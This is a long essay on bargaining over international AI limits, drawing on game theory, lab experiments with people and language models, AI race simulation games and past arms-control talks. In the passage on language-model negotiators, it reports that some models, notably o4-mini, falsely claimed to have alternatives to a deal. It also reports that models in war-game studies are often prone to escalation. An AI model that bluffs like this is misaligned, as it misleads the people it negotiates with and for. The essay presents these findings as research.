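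Separate offers are a serious threat to a middle-power coalition. In the version of the ten-party treaty that requires eight members, each member gets 34 points under the treaty and would get 9.5 without it. If the treaty lapses when one member leaves, a superpower could break up the coalition by paying a single member slightly more than 24.5 points. The other seven would lose 171.5 points between them. They could outbid the superpower by contributing 3.5 points each, but only if they learned of the offer in time and trusted one another to pay.

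A superpower might not have to pay that much. If it convinced each member that another was about to leave, the treaty would look doomed, and each would have reason to accept almost any offer before the others did. A treaty that could survive the loss of a few members would be harder to break, but it would also give each member more reason to free ride.

Separate deals already appeal to some middle powers. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure. The country's money and energy helped it win good terms. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that states are struggling to stay out of both the American and Chinese camps because trade, technology and finance tie them closely to the two powers.

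The research group Forethought recommends that middle powers bargain for access to the best American AI instead of trying to stop the race. They would host data centres, supply chips and give Washington diplomatic and military support. If Washington refused them access, they would turn to China. This strategy doesn't need a large coalition, and each country can start on its own. It also gives a government something useful now, whereas the middle-power treaty requires it to bear the cost of sanctions in the hope that enough others will do the same.

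The best argument against allying with a superpower is that the deal may be worth little after the race. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls such an alliance a "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to win the race without losing control of its AI or fighting a devastating war, and then respect its ally's independence when nothing forced it to. If it had a 50% chance of winning, an 80% chance of avoiding both disasters and a 50% chance of keeping its word, the wager would have a 20% chance of success. A government that cared only about surviving as an independent state would then do better with a treaty that had a more than 20% chance of stopping the race.

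Forethought recognises that the United States could break its promises once it had superintelligence. It suggests that middle powers demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access, and press for AI systems designed to refuse to attack other countries. It expects both demands to be difficult, and the second might require the United States to give up political and military control to AI permanently. A superpower can more easily make credible offers of immediate chips, investment and access. Such offers are most likely to divide the middle powers early, which is also when their treaty would have the best chance of working.

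## Do people and AI models bargain as the theory predicts?

Most of the models so far assume that each party cares only about its own payoff and can work out what the others will do. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people to bargain in laboratories. Computer scientists now run similar tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Do people ignore a modest alternative?

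In a 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues, the outside option principle predicted people's agreements better than splitting the difference did. Under this principle, a bargainer's modest alternative to a deal does not change its terms.

A broader test, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993), varied the cost of delay, the players' outside options, the chance that the game would suddenly end, and who moved first. The results were less favourable to the theory and largely refuted its predictions. Players often wasted some of the money available. Those without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this.

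People's behaviour still tended to differ more between two versions of the game when the theory predicted a larger difference. The theory therefore seems better at predicting the direction in which an alternative moves a deal than the exact terms. A leader that cut off a laggard's alternatives might also gain less than the formulas predict, because a party with no alternatives may still refuse poor terms.

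### Two ideas of a fair share

In *Outside Options and Social Comparison in 3-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Knez and Camerer (1995) had a proposer offer to divide $10 with each of two respondents, who could only accept or refuse. One respondent would get $2 by refusing and the other would get $4. Respondents refused about half the offers, more than in similar experiments, and the rate stayed high over five trials. If people cared only about money, the respondent with the $4 alternative would have accepted anything above $4, and few offers would have failed.

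Knez and Camerer suggest that the outside options led the players to disagree about how much they were dividing. A proposer might think of the sum as $10 and consider $5 fair. A respondent with an outside option of $4 might regard that money as already its own and ask for half of the other $6 as well, making $7. If the proposer had no alternative, the outside option principle would also give the respondent $5, and splitting the difference would give it $7. Bargainers can apparently disagree about which rule to use, as economists do, with each side choosing the one that favours it.

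Half the respondents demanded more when they knew others were being offered more. If Washington gave one ally generous access to its best models, other allies might raise their demands even though their own alternatives had not changed.

Refusing an unfair offer cost these players a few dollars at most. A government with much more to lose might accept terms it resented, so the 50% rate is weak evidence of how often diplomats would fail. The experiment does show that players can fail to agree even when they know each other's alternatives exactly.

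### Leaving someone out

A proposer can avoid some demands for a fair share by dealing with fewer people. In *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (Okada and Riedl, 1999), a proposer chose between an agreement with both other players and an agreement with only one, which left the third player with nothing. A pair always had less to divide than all three players did, by between 6.7% and 30%. On the scale of the earlier examples, the full agreement would be worth 120 points and a pair's agreement between 84 and 112.

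If the two other players would accept any small sum, the proposer would do best to include both and keep nearly all of the 120 points. Instead, a large majority of proposers included only one. This left out between one-sixth and almost one-third of the participants and wasted 5% to 20% of the available money.

Okada and Riedl explain this by people's readiness to punish unfair offers. Suppose each of the other players would reject any offer below 30 points. The proposer could then keep 60 points from the full agreement, but 82 from a pair worth 112. If the pair were worth only 84, the proposer would keep 54 and do better by including everyone. In the later published version, they report that proposers mostly chose a pair when pairs had a relatively high value.

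The leader in Ray and Vohra's 1999 model also left someone out, because the third party could hold out for more by making a counteroffer. In the experiment, the fear that someone would reject an unfair offer was enough to cause the exclusion. The excluded player in the experiment could not retaliate, but a state left out of an AI agreement could build its own models or sell equipment to a rival, which would give the others a stronger reason to include it.

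### Refusing a partial agreement

People can also refuse to go ahead unless everyone joins. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) put people into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points to keep or contribute to a common pool. In one version, each point in the pool gave every player 0.4 points, whether or not they had contributed.

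Players could also volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers then voted on whether to go ahead, and any one of them could stop it by voting no. If nobody contributed, each player would keep 20 points. If three players formed the organisation, each would get about 23 after sharing its running costs, while the fourth could keep its points and end up with 44. If all four joined, each would get 31.5.

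The theory's most specific prediction is that three of the four players will form an organisation and the fourth will free ride, because three is the smallest number that gains by forming one. In a second version, each contributed point earned every player 0.65 points, so two members were enough to gain. But 83% of the organisations that people formed in the first version, and 68% in the second, included all four players.

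| Players who volunteered | Share that went ahead, 0.4 version | Share that went ahead, 0.65 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

When only three people volunteered in the first version, they usually chose not to form an organisation, even though it would have benefited all three. Kosfeld and colleagues followed four groups in which one player stopped volunteering after the full organisation had formed. Each time, the other three refused to continue without that player and cut their contributions. The player came back in the next round unless the game had ended.

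Chander and Tulkens assumed this kind of threat. In the experiment, carrying it out could leave players better off despite an initial loss. In the first version, three players who refused to go ahead without the fourth each gave up about 3 points for one round. If the fourth player then came back, each of the three gained about 8 points a round.

The threat works only if more rounds will follow. In the second version, all eleven groups formed an organisation in round 19, but only six did in round 20, the last, when nobody could be brought back. An AI race that one side might win permanently could have a last round of this kind.

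Insisting on full membership is also risky, because the group may end up with nothing. On average, players in the first version contributed 10.6 of their 20 points, compared with 5.0 in a control game without the organisation. In the second version, they contributed 14.1 points with the organisation and 12.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Governments that behaved like these players might reject a useful limit because one important rival stayed out.

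In another experiment, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few people joined a coalition when its members had to do everything that would benefit the coalition as a whole, as the theory of small coalitions predicts.

Kosfeld and colleagues paid 164 participants an average of €23.90 for about two hours. The players were identical, and the experiment collected members' contributions automatically. It is therefore good evidence about whether people will join an agreement that binds them, but it cannot show whether they would sign one that a rival might secretly break.

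### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Views about fairness caused these breakdowns even though the players knew the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) showed in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that uncertainty about a shared danger can also cause breakdowns. In their games, a group suffers a catastrophe if its members do too little to avoid it.

Suppose ten parties will each lose 30 points unless their total restraint reaches 60 units, and each party also loses 1 point for every unit it provides. If the other nine provide 54 units, the tenth will provide the last 6, because it would lose 6 points by doing so and 30 by not. So if each party expects the others to provide 6 units each, all ten will do so.

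Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 90 units. An extra unit of restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe by at most 1/60. That reduction is worth half a point to the party that provides the unit, but the party gives up 1 point to provide it. No party has a reason to provide any restraint, although all ten would be better off if each provided 9 units and removed the danger completely.

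Uncertainty about the size of the loss does less harm. If the parties know that the threshold is 60 but think they could lose anywhere from 10 to 50 points in the catastrophe, the tenth party will still contribute 6 points to avoid it.

Barrett and Dannenberg's participants behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When they knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made cooperation virtually certain, even if they were uncertain about the damage. Cooperation was no longer virtually certain when they did not know where the threshold lay. A later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction that cooperation fails once this uncertainty passes a certain point. In the example, that point comes when the possible thresholds cover a range of 30 units. People's behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around the predicted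 point.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this research and reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold almost always cross it. They still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

These results matter for AI because developers do not know at what level of capability they would lose control of a system. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, by contrast, both firms know where the safety threshold is. If governments respond like these participants, evidence that narrows down where the danger begins may do more to help them agree on a limit than evidence that a catastrophe would be even worse. The comparison with climate change is imperfect, because emissions add up across countries, whereas one AI developer could cross a threshold alone. Even a known threshold would protect people only if every capable developer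 stayed below it.

### Do language models respond to their alternatives?

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives a reason for caution about using language models in place of people in bargaining research, even though models can play thousands of games cheaply. It presented twelve models with a fixed series of offers and varied their outside option, which is what they would get by refusing. A player that wanted the most points would refuse offers below its outside option and accept offers above it.

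Only one of the twelve models moved its cut-off for accepting offers to match the new outside option. Two moved theirs in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved theirs the wrong way. One model accepted every offer, taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. Another had a cut-off only after the payoffs changed, and that cut-off matched the usual human level instead of the new outside option. The paper interprets such a cut-off as memorised. An average refusal rate would hide these differences and might make a model that doesn't respond to its situation look human.

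Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found that a model could respond correctly to its own outside option but overlook everyone else's. Three copies of a model each represented a different group and were told to get the most for it. One copy requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and the plan passed only if all three approved it. The table gives the payoffs from one game.

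| Plan | Proposer | Party that made the request | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer should have offered the plan in the last row, which was the best for its own group among the plans everyone had reason to accept. Instead, it offered a plan that would have left the requesting party 9 points worse off than no deal. That party voted no, so the proposer's group got 41 points instead of 57.

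Ali ran 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model. The groups agreed on a plan that helped everyone in only 6 games. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, they agreed on such a plan in 31 games. This was still no better than chance, because two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have put one of those two to the vote half the time.

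The same model voted without mistakes. Across both versions, it approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party that stood to lose refused all 83 of the others. Voting was easier than proposing because each voter saw its own two payoffs side by side. In Knez and Camerer's experiment, people turned down offers that would have paid them more than refusing, whereas these talks failed because the proposer kept making offers that another party was sure to refuse.

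Voting rules also changed the results. Ali had another model, GPT-4.1, play 12 games with conflicting interests, twice each under majority rule and twice each under unanimity. Majority rule produced agreements in 15 of 24 attempts, and each agreement left one group worse off than no deal. Unanimity prevented such losses but produced only two agreements.

### Coalitions of language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 to test whether the models would form stable groups. They counted the groups as stable if no model preferred to be in a different one. The groups were stable 42% of the time with ordinary instructions, and 73% of the time when the instructions led the models through a comparison of possible coalitions.

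Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends more on consistent choices than on perfect ones. A model can stay in a mediocre group if it always prefers that group, but it keeps disrupting the groups if its answer changes each time. GPT-4 chose almost at random when two coalitions differed by less than 0.15 on the researchers' scale, and some pairs differed by only 0.08.

Their game has no externalities, because each model's payoff depends only on the members of its own group. It therefore cannot show how models would respond to a rival's alliance. All three models are also several generations old, so their success rates may be a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

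### What models can reveal about people and states

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares models with people more directly. In the 2025 study, 216 Americans traded chips in groups of three, with each player valuing the chips differently. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the same games. People and models gained similar amounts, but the models conceded more, and people had their offers refused more often. People and models never played each other, so the experiment does not show which would do better if they did.

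People and AI models can reach similar totals by different methods. According to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), 30% of human negotiating strategies involved listening actively and asking questions to understand the other side, compared with less than 5% for every model tested. Some models, especially OpenAI's o4-mini, falsely claimed to have alternatives to a deal. If a government negotiated through such a model, other parties might be less likely to believe it about its real alternatives.

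In one respect the models behaved as theory would suggest, finishing talks faster when delay reduced the value of a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had nine models bargain as buyers and sellers with private information. The 540 negotiations without a penalty for delay lasted 4.1 rounds on average. Another 540, in which each round took a tenth off the value of a deal for the buyer and three-tenths for the seller, averaged 3.3.

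Models are harder to use as substitutes for governments. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulated talks between political parties, notes that developers train models to be neutral and agreeable, so they make poor partisans. Its researchers had to train their models further to keep them loyal to a party. Yet *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that studies of models in war games often find them prone to escalation. The paper does not claim that models behave like human leaders or states.

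Instructions may explain part of this contrast. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates nuclear crises, and the instructions for one scenario state that defeat would destroy the country's independence and that "all options must be considered". If a model then escalates, it is difficult to tell how much of its aggression comes from the instructions. Such role-play is useful for testing models that might advise governments, but it is weak evidence of what those governments would do on their own.

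### People playing an AI race

In some simulation games, people play governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The players represented at least four parties, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to build AI powerful enough to transform the world.

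Companies usually sided with their home governments, so the race became a contest between two national blocs. The losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. This gives some support to the premise of mutual assured AI malfunction, that a state would attack to prevent a rival's victory. It is less encouraging about deterrence, because the threat of attack had not stopped the race.

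International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, but they were hard to reach and keep. Cooperation usually happened only when governments took control of companies or formed partnerships with them. Even players who had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Players also often stole AI models or the secrets behind them, which would weaken any agreement that depended on the leader staying ahead.

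These findings come from a structured interview with the three people who led the sessions. The game starts from conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so the players' racing is weak evidence that governments would race. How agreements broke down is more informative, because the players chose for themselves whether to deceive one another.

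Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The organisers came to think the most important promise was that democratic and non-democratic governments would both keep their autonomy, whoever built the most powerful AI. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if such an agreement was in place. This promise is a response to the commitment problem. The sessions lasted less than five hours on average, so they could show whether players would make the promise, but not whether a real winner would keep it for decades.

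## What do earlier arms-limitation talks show?

Arms-limitation talks are better evidence than laboratory games of which alternatives real negotiators cared about, because governments bargained for years at a time with their security at stake, while the games last a few hours and players have little at stake. The talks are weaker evidence of cause and effect, since there are few cases and many things changed at once in each one.

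### Why Japan accepted a smaller fleet

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to stop building battleships and scrap some if other powers did the same. He proposed a ratio of 5:5:3 for the largest warships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than the 60% this ratio gave them. Under the treaty's final limits, the difference came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

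Japan's alternative to a naval treaty was to keep building warships. It had just launched the *Mutsu*, the world's largest battleship, but the United States had seven battleships and six battle cruisers under construction (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*). Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). Moderates in Japan feared that an arms race would burden the economy. Japan could therefore do better by accepting a smaller fleet than America's than by falling further behind in a race.

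The Americans also knew how far Japan would retreat. On 28 November, Tokyo cabled its delegates that they could accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office read the message on 2 December, and Japan accepted the ratio about a week later. NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history from the US signals intelligence agency, concludes that Hughes had only to keep pressing. In the earlier example of hidden strength, a leader that made a low offer risked a race because it did not know the laggard's minimum. Hughes knew Japan's minimum, so he could make a low offer without that risk. The agency's later account, *The Black Chamber* (2021), describes the decoded messages as of mixed importance because some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, but it agrees that they helped move Japan to its minimum.

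Even so, Hughes had to give something in return. On the day Yardley's office read the cable, Katō told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he did not know how to justify 60% to his own people. He asked the United States not to add to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered not to fortify several Japanese islands. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a State Department official reading the minutes of this meeting aloud in 1936 and concluding that the freeze was largely an American concession. The final treaty included the freeze but left out Hawaii. An American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan without strong bases in the western Pacific, so the freeze made Japan safer with a 60% fleet than the ratio suggests.

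Hughes had also conceded something that Japan valued highly but the United States was unlikely to use. At the 1936 meeting, an admiral remarked that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and a general called the islands indefensible.

The conference also changed Japan's alliances. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and Americans suspected them of working together. The alliance was due for renewal, but Britain was short of money after the First World War and wanted good relations with Washington, so Japan could not count on British help in an arms race. The two countries replaced their alliance with what an article from the U.S. Naval Institute calls a "face-saving" treaty that also included the United States and France. Katō said this wider treaty would greatly help him accept the ratio.

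The prospect of an expensive naval race best explains why Japan wanted a limit at all, and the freeze on bases probably did most to make this one acceptable. The codebreakers affected the ratio Japan accepted more than its decision to accept a limit. In *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American naval critic argued that the quarrel over 60% or 70% hid Japan's real objective. If he was right, Yardley had discovered the lowest ratio Japan would accept, but the ratio mattered less to Japan than that objective.

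### Why Japan's acceptance lapsed

Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, less than ten years after the conference. By the mid-1930s, Japan was demanding a fleet as large as the American one. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and it walked out of the next naval conference when the others refused parity. Many Japanese officers had never accepted the 60% limit, and as the armed forces gained power at home, the people Katō had struggled to persuade came to decide policy.

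The Washington bargain linked ships, bases and alliances. This made agreement possible in 1921, but it also meant that a breach on one issue removed the reason to honour the others. In 1936, Britain suggested keeping the freeze on Pacific fortifications without the rest of the bargain. The American officials in Pell's memorandum refused. Norman Davis, who led their discussion, said the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a promise of political stability and had got instability instead.

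The political scientist Hedley Bull, cited in Goldstein and Maurer's book, warned Cold War negotiators that the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. A cap on training compute could likewise send talent and money into better algorithms.

A fixed ratio would be much harder to maintain in AI. Battleships took years to build and their power per ton rose slowly, while better algorithms can make the same amount of compute several times more effective within a year. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a side limited to three-fifths of its rival's compute could make up the difference in under six months if the rival's algorithms did not improve. Governments also owned their navies, whereas a government that signed an AI treaty would be promising restraint on behalf of private companies.

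### Why states could limit battleships but not aircraft

The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars, but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the difference to how much each side could observe without the other's help. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so only inspectors could check a limit on air forces. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

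A simple example illustrates the trade-off between proving compliance and keeping secrets. Suppose a state would gain 30 points by arming in secret but lose 10 if its rival noticed. It complies only if the chance of detection is at least 75%. The two sides need no inspectors if the rival's spies and satellites already provide an 80% chance, but if they provide only 50%, inspectors have to raise it to at least 75%.

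Now suppose that each time inspectors raise detection by 5 percentage points, they also reveal secrets worth 1 point to the rival in a conflict. Raising detection from 50% to 75% then gives the rival 5 points. The rival will still honour the agreement if it prefers it to conflict by 6 points, but not if it prefers it by only 4. In the second case, the first state refuses to let the inspectors in.

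Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however much a state could gain by arming. A rival that saw cheating at once could respond just as well as if there had never been an agreement. This is encouraging for AI, where the gain from cheating might be enormous. But the result assumes that restraint does not weaken anyone's ability to respond. That assumption would fail if one side's research teams dispersed during a long pause while the other's stayed together.

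Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races in the interwar years, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared they would help his enemies overthrow him. He had some reason to fear this, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, if China refused access to its data centres, this would not prove that it was cheating.

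The Cold War provides a closer test, because the rivals stayed the same while monitoring improved. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made silos easy to count. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept the same inspections. The two sides later agreed to station inspectors at a single production site, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The treaty that followed in 1987 eliminated a class of missiles.

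The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit the capabilities their goals depend on. It also complains that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Iraq partly supports this view, because Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended. The 1987 treaty counts against it, but the Soviet Union had a new leader by then, so better inspections may not fully explain the agreement.

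Large data centres, like battleships, are easy to find. But AI chips, like aircraft, have both civilian and military uses, and an inspector outside the building cannot tell whether they are serving a hospital or a weapons programme. Private ownership may make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites with no security role, because these sites have fewer secrets to expose. That advantage shrinks as armed forces and intelligence agencies start using the same data centres as everyone else.

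### The laggard that was asked to stop first

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, starting with uranium mines, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the controls were working.

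The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls afterwards. A UN commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The order of disarmament mattered because whichever side went first had to trust the other to follow. Suppose Moscow valued a working ban at 50 points, having its own bomb at 35, and a world in which only the Americans had the bomb at 10. Moscow would then have gained by stopping first only if it thought the Americans were more than 62.5% likely to disarm later. Suppose Washington also valued the ban at 50, but valued keeping its lead at 40 and disarming while Moscow secretly built a bomb at 5. Washington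 would then have needed to be about 78% sure of Soviet compliance before disarming first. If both governments were less confident than that, neither would have gone first, even though both preferred a working ban.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would also have kept its knowledge of how to make atomic bombs after giving them up, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it learned. No change to the timetable could have removed that inequality. A pause in AI development would leave the leading side's researchers with a similar advantage in knowledge.

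The timetable was only part of the reason Baruch's plan failed. Stalin had already ordered a bomb programme, and a secretive state had much to fear from foreign inspectors. The Americans were worried too. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would reduce Soviet concealment but reveal more American secrets. The failure of the naval treaties had also made compromise harder. According to Goldstein and Maurer's book, sceptics in the debate over Baruch's plan cited those treaties as proof that any agreement needed tight enforcement, which was one of the things Moscow objected to.

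An AI agreement could avoid the Baruch Plan's sequence by having both sides stop at once or in small exchanges, like the staged pause described earlier. Giving up what already exists would be harder than in 1946. Observers can watch engineers take a bomb apart, but a developer that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. Companies also own the leading AI models, whereas the American government owned every American bomb. Controlling the raw materials might be easier, because a few plants make nearly all advanced chips, while uranium is found in many countries.

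### Taking away a state's other suppliers

The Soviet Union refused nuclear limits on itself but later joined the United States in limiting other states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognised five states as nuclear powers. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

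Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, attribute much of this success to the two superpowers acting together. Suppose a bomb is worth 20 points to a state. If one superpower imposes 15 points of sanctions and the other offers 10 points of help to win the state over, the state still gains 15 points by building the bomb. If each superpower imposes 15 points of sanctions, the state loses 10 points by building it.

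Collusion alone would burden the superpowers heavily. If each superpower loses 3 points for every state it sanctions, each would lose 90 by restraining 30 states by force. If 25 of the 30 comply willingly, the loss falls to 15. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that coercing a few states and bargaining with the rest depend on each other. Most states comply partly because they expect the superpowers to restrain their neighbours too.

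Coe and Vaynman think the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because both had learned from France and China that allies with their own bombs were harder to control. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the two sides' growing equality in weapons. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, similarly sees arms control as a way for both to contain challenges to their dominance. On any of these accounts, they cooperated because the spread of the bomb threatened them both, and they remained bitter rivals elsewhere.

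Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, looks at the same problem from the buyer's side. When many suppliers compete to sell reactors, fuel and training, a state that wants a bomb can play them off against one another for better terms, including fewer checks on how it uses what it buys. It doesn't need to threaten to go elsewhere, because each supplier knows that it could. Great powers can restrain this market, but Gheorghe expects them to be less effective when there are several of them and when their rivalry is intense.

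| Period | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74, intense superpower rivalry | 7 | One every 4 years |
| 1975–90, better superpower relations | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014, one superpower | 1 (and one state gave them up) | One in 24 years |

The slowdown fits Gheorghe's theory, but ten states are too few to rule out other explanations. The first period includes the United States, which built its bomb before there was a market. Another possible explanation is that the states that most wanted a bomb got one first. Gheorghe predicts that nuclear weapons will spread faster again as the world comes to have several great powers.

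A protector can also make a bomb less attractive by offering security in its place. The historian Francis Gavin credits American alliances and security guarantees with restraining several states. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, asks how much of that restraint came from the promises and how much from the American troops stationed in countries such as West Germany and South Korea. A government that doubts its protector will come to its aid may find troops on its soil more convincing than a promise, because an attack would kill some of them too.

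India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Countries outside the treaty fared better when a superpower needed them. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would now "set that aside for the time being". American officials then pressed Pakistan, as they had pressed Israel and South Africa, not to test or reveal a bomb. Brands counts this pressure as a partial success.

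Earlier arms talks are a better guide to limiting AI chips than AI models. Chipmaking is so concentrated that the United States, China and a few suppliers could deny a newcomer the hardware to train the most advanced systems, if they agreed to. But anyone can copy an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. A security guarantee would also be a less complete substitute for advanced AI than for nuclear weapons, which have no commercial use. A country without advanced AI might lose income as well as military power, so it would probably want access to someone else's systems along with protection.

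### Rivals with a common enemy

*The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) compares MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence to alliances in which rivals joined forces against a shared threat, and gives seven examples. The treaty's drafters think non-proliferation is the wrong comparison because the treaty would stop the superpowers too.

| Coalition | What the enemy had done | Limits of the cooperation |
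|---|---|---|
| Greek cities against Persia, 481–479 BC | Prepared a second invasion of Greece | Thebes went over to Persia |
| Spain, Venice and the Papal States against the Ottomans, 1571–73 | Invaded Cyprus, which Venice ruled | Venice made a separate peace |
| Britain, France, the Ottomans and Sardinia against Russia, 1854–56 | Occupied Ottoman-ruled lands | Russia had not attacked Britain or France |
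| Allies in the First World War | Invaded Belgium and France | Russia made a separate peace in 1918 |
| Allies in the Second World War | Invaded the Soviet Union | Moscow had a pact with Germany until then |
| Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan, 1936–46 | Seized Manchuria, then invaded the rest of China | The partners fought each other during the war |
| Coalition against Islamic State, 2014–19 | Seized much of Iraq and Syria | The United States and Iran fought in parallel, without an alliance |

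These cases show that deep hostility doesn't always prevent cooperation. They are weaker evidence that a shared danger will produce it, because MIRI chose coalitions that did form. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on an alliance against Germany. Stalin had another offer, from Hitler, and signed a pact with him in August. He joined the coalition only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and left him with no alternative.

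In AI, each superpower has an alternative to joining a coalition, because it can hope that it, and not its rival, will control superintelligence. Spain had no such hope of owning the Ottoman fleet by getting to it first. MIRI expects some governments and companies to find the prospect of control so attractive that threats could not deter them, so it wants states that fear superintelligence to make it impossible to build. It concedes that critics could call the danger from superintelligence unclear, not truly external, or impossible to defeat, but expects the danger to become clearer with time. Private developers complicate the comparison further, since the members' own companies would be doing some of the "enemy's" work.

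Duration is also a problem. MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades, but acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The longest-lived of the seven coalitions it cites, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years by MIRI's dates and ended in civil war.

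## What have the US-China talks and the choices of third countries shown so far?

The United States and China have held talks on AI since 2024. They have agreed that humans should control some of its most dangerous uses, but they have not agreed to any limit on its development.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November that year and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding covered only that use of AI and did not restrict which models either side could build.

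Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their Beijing summit in May led to a joint Board of Trade. In September, officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng leading the two sides. China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

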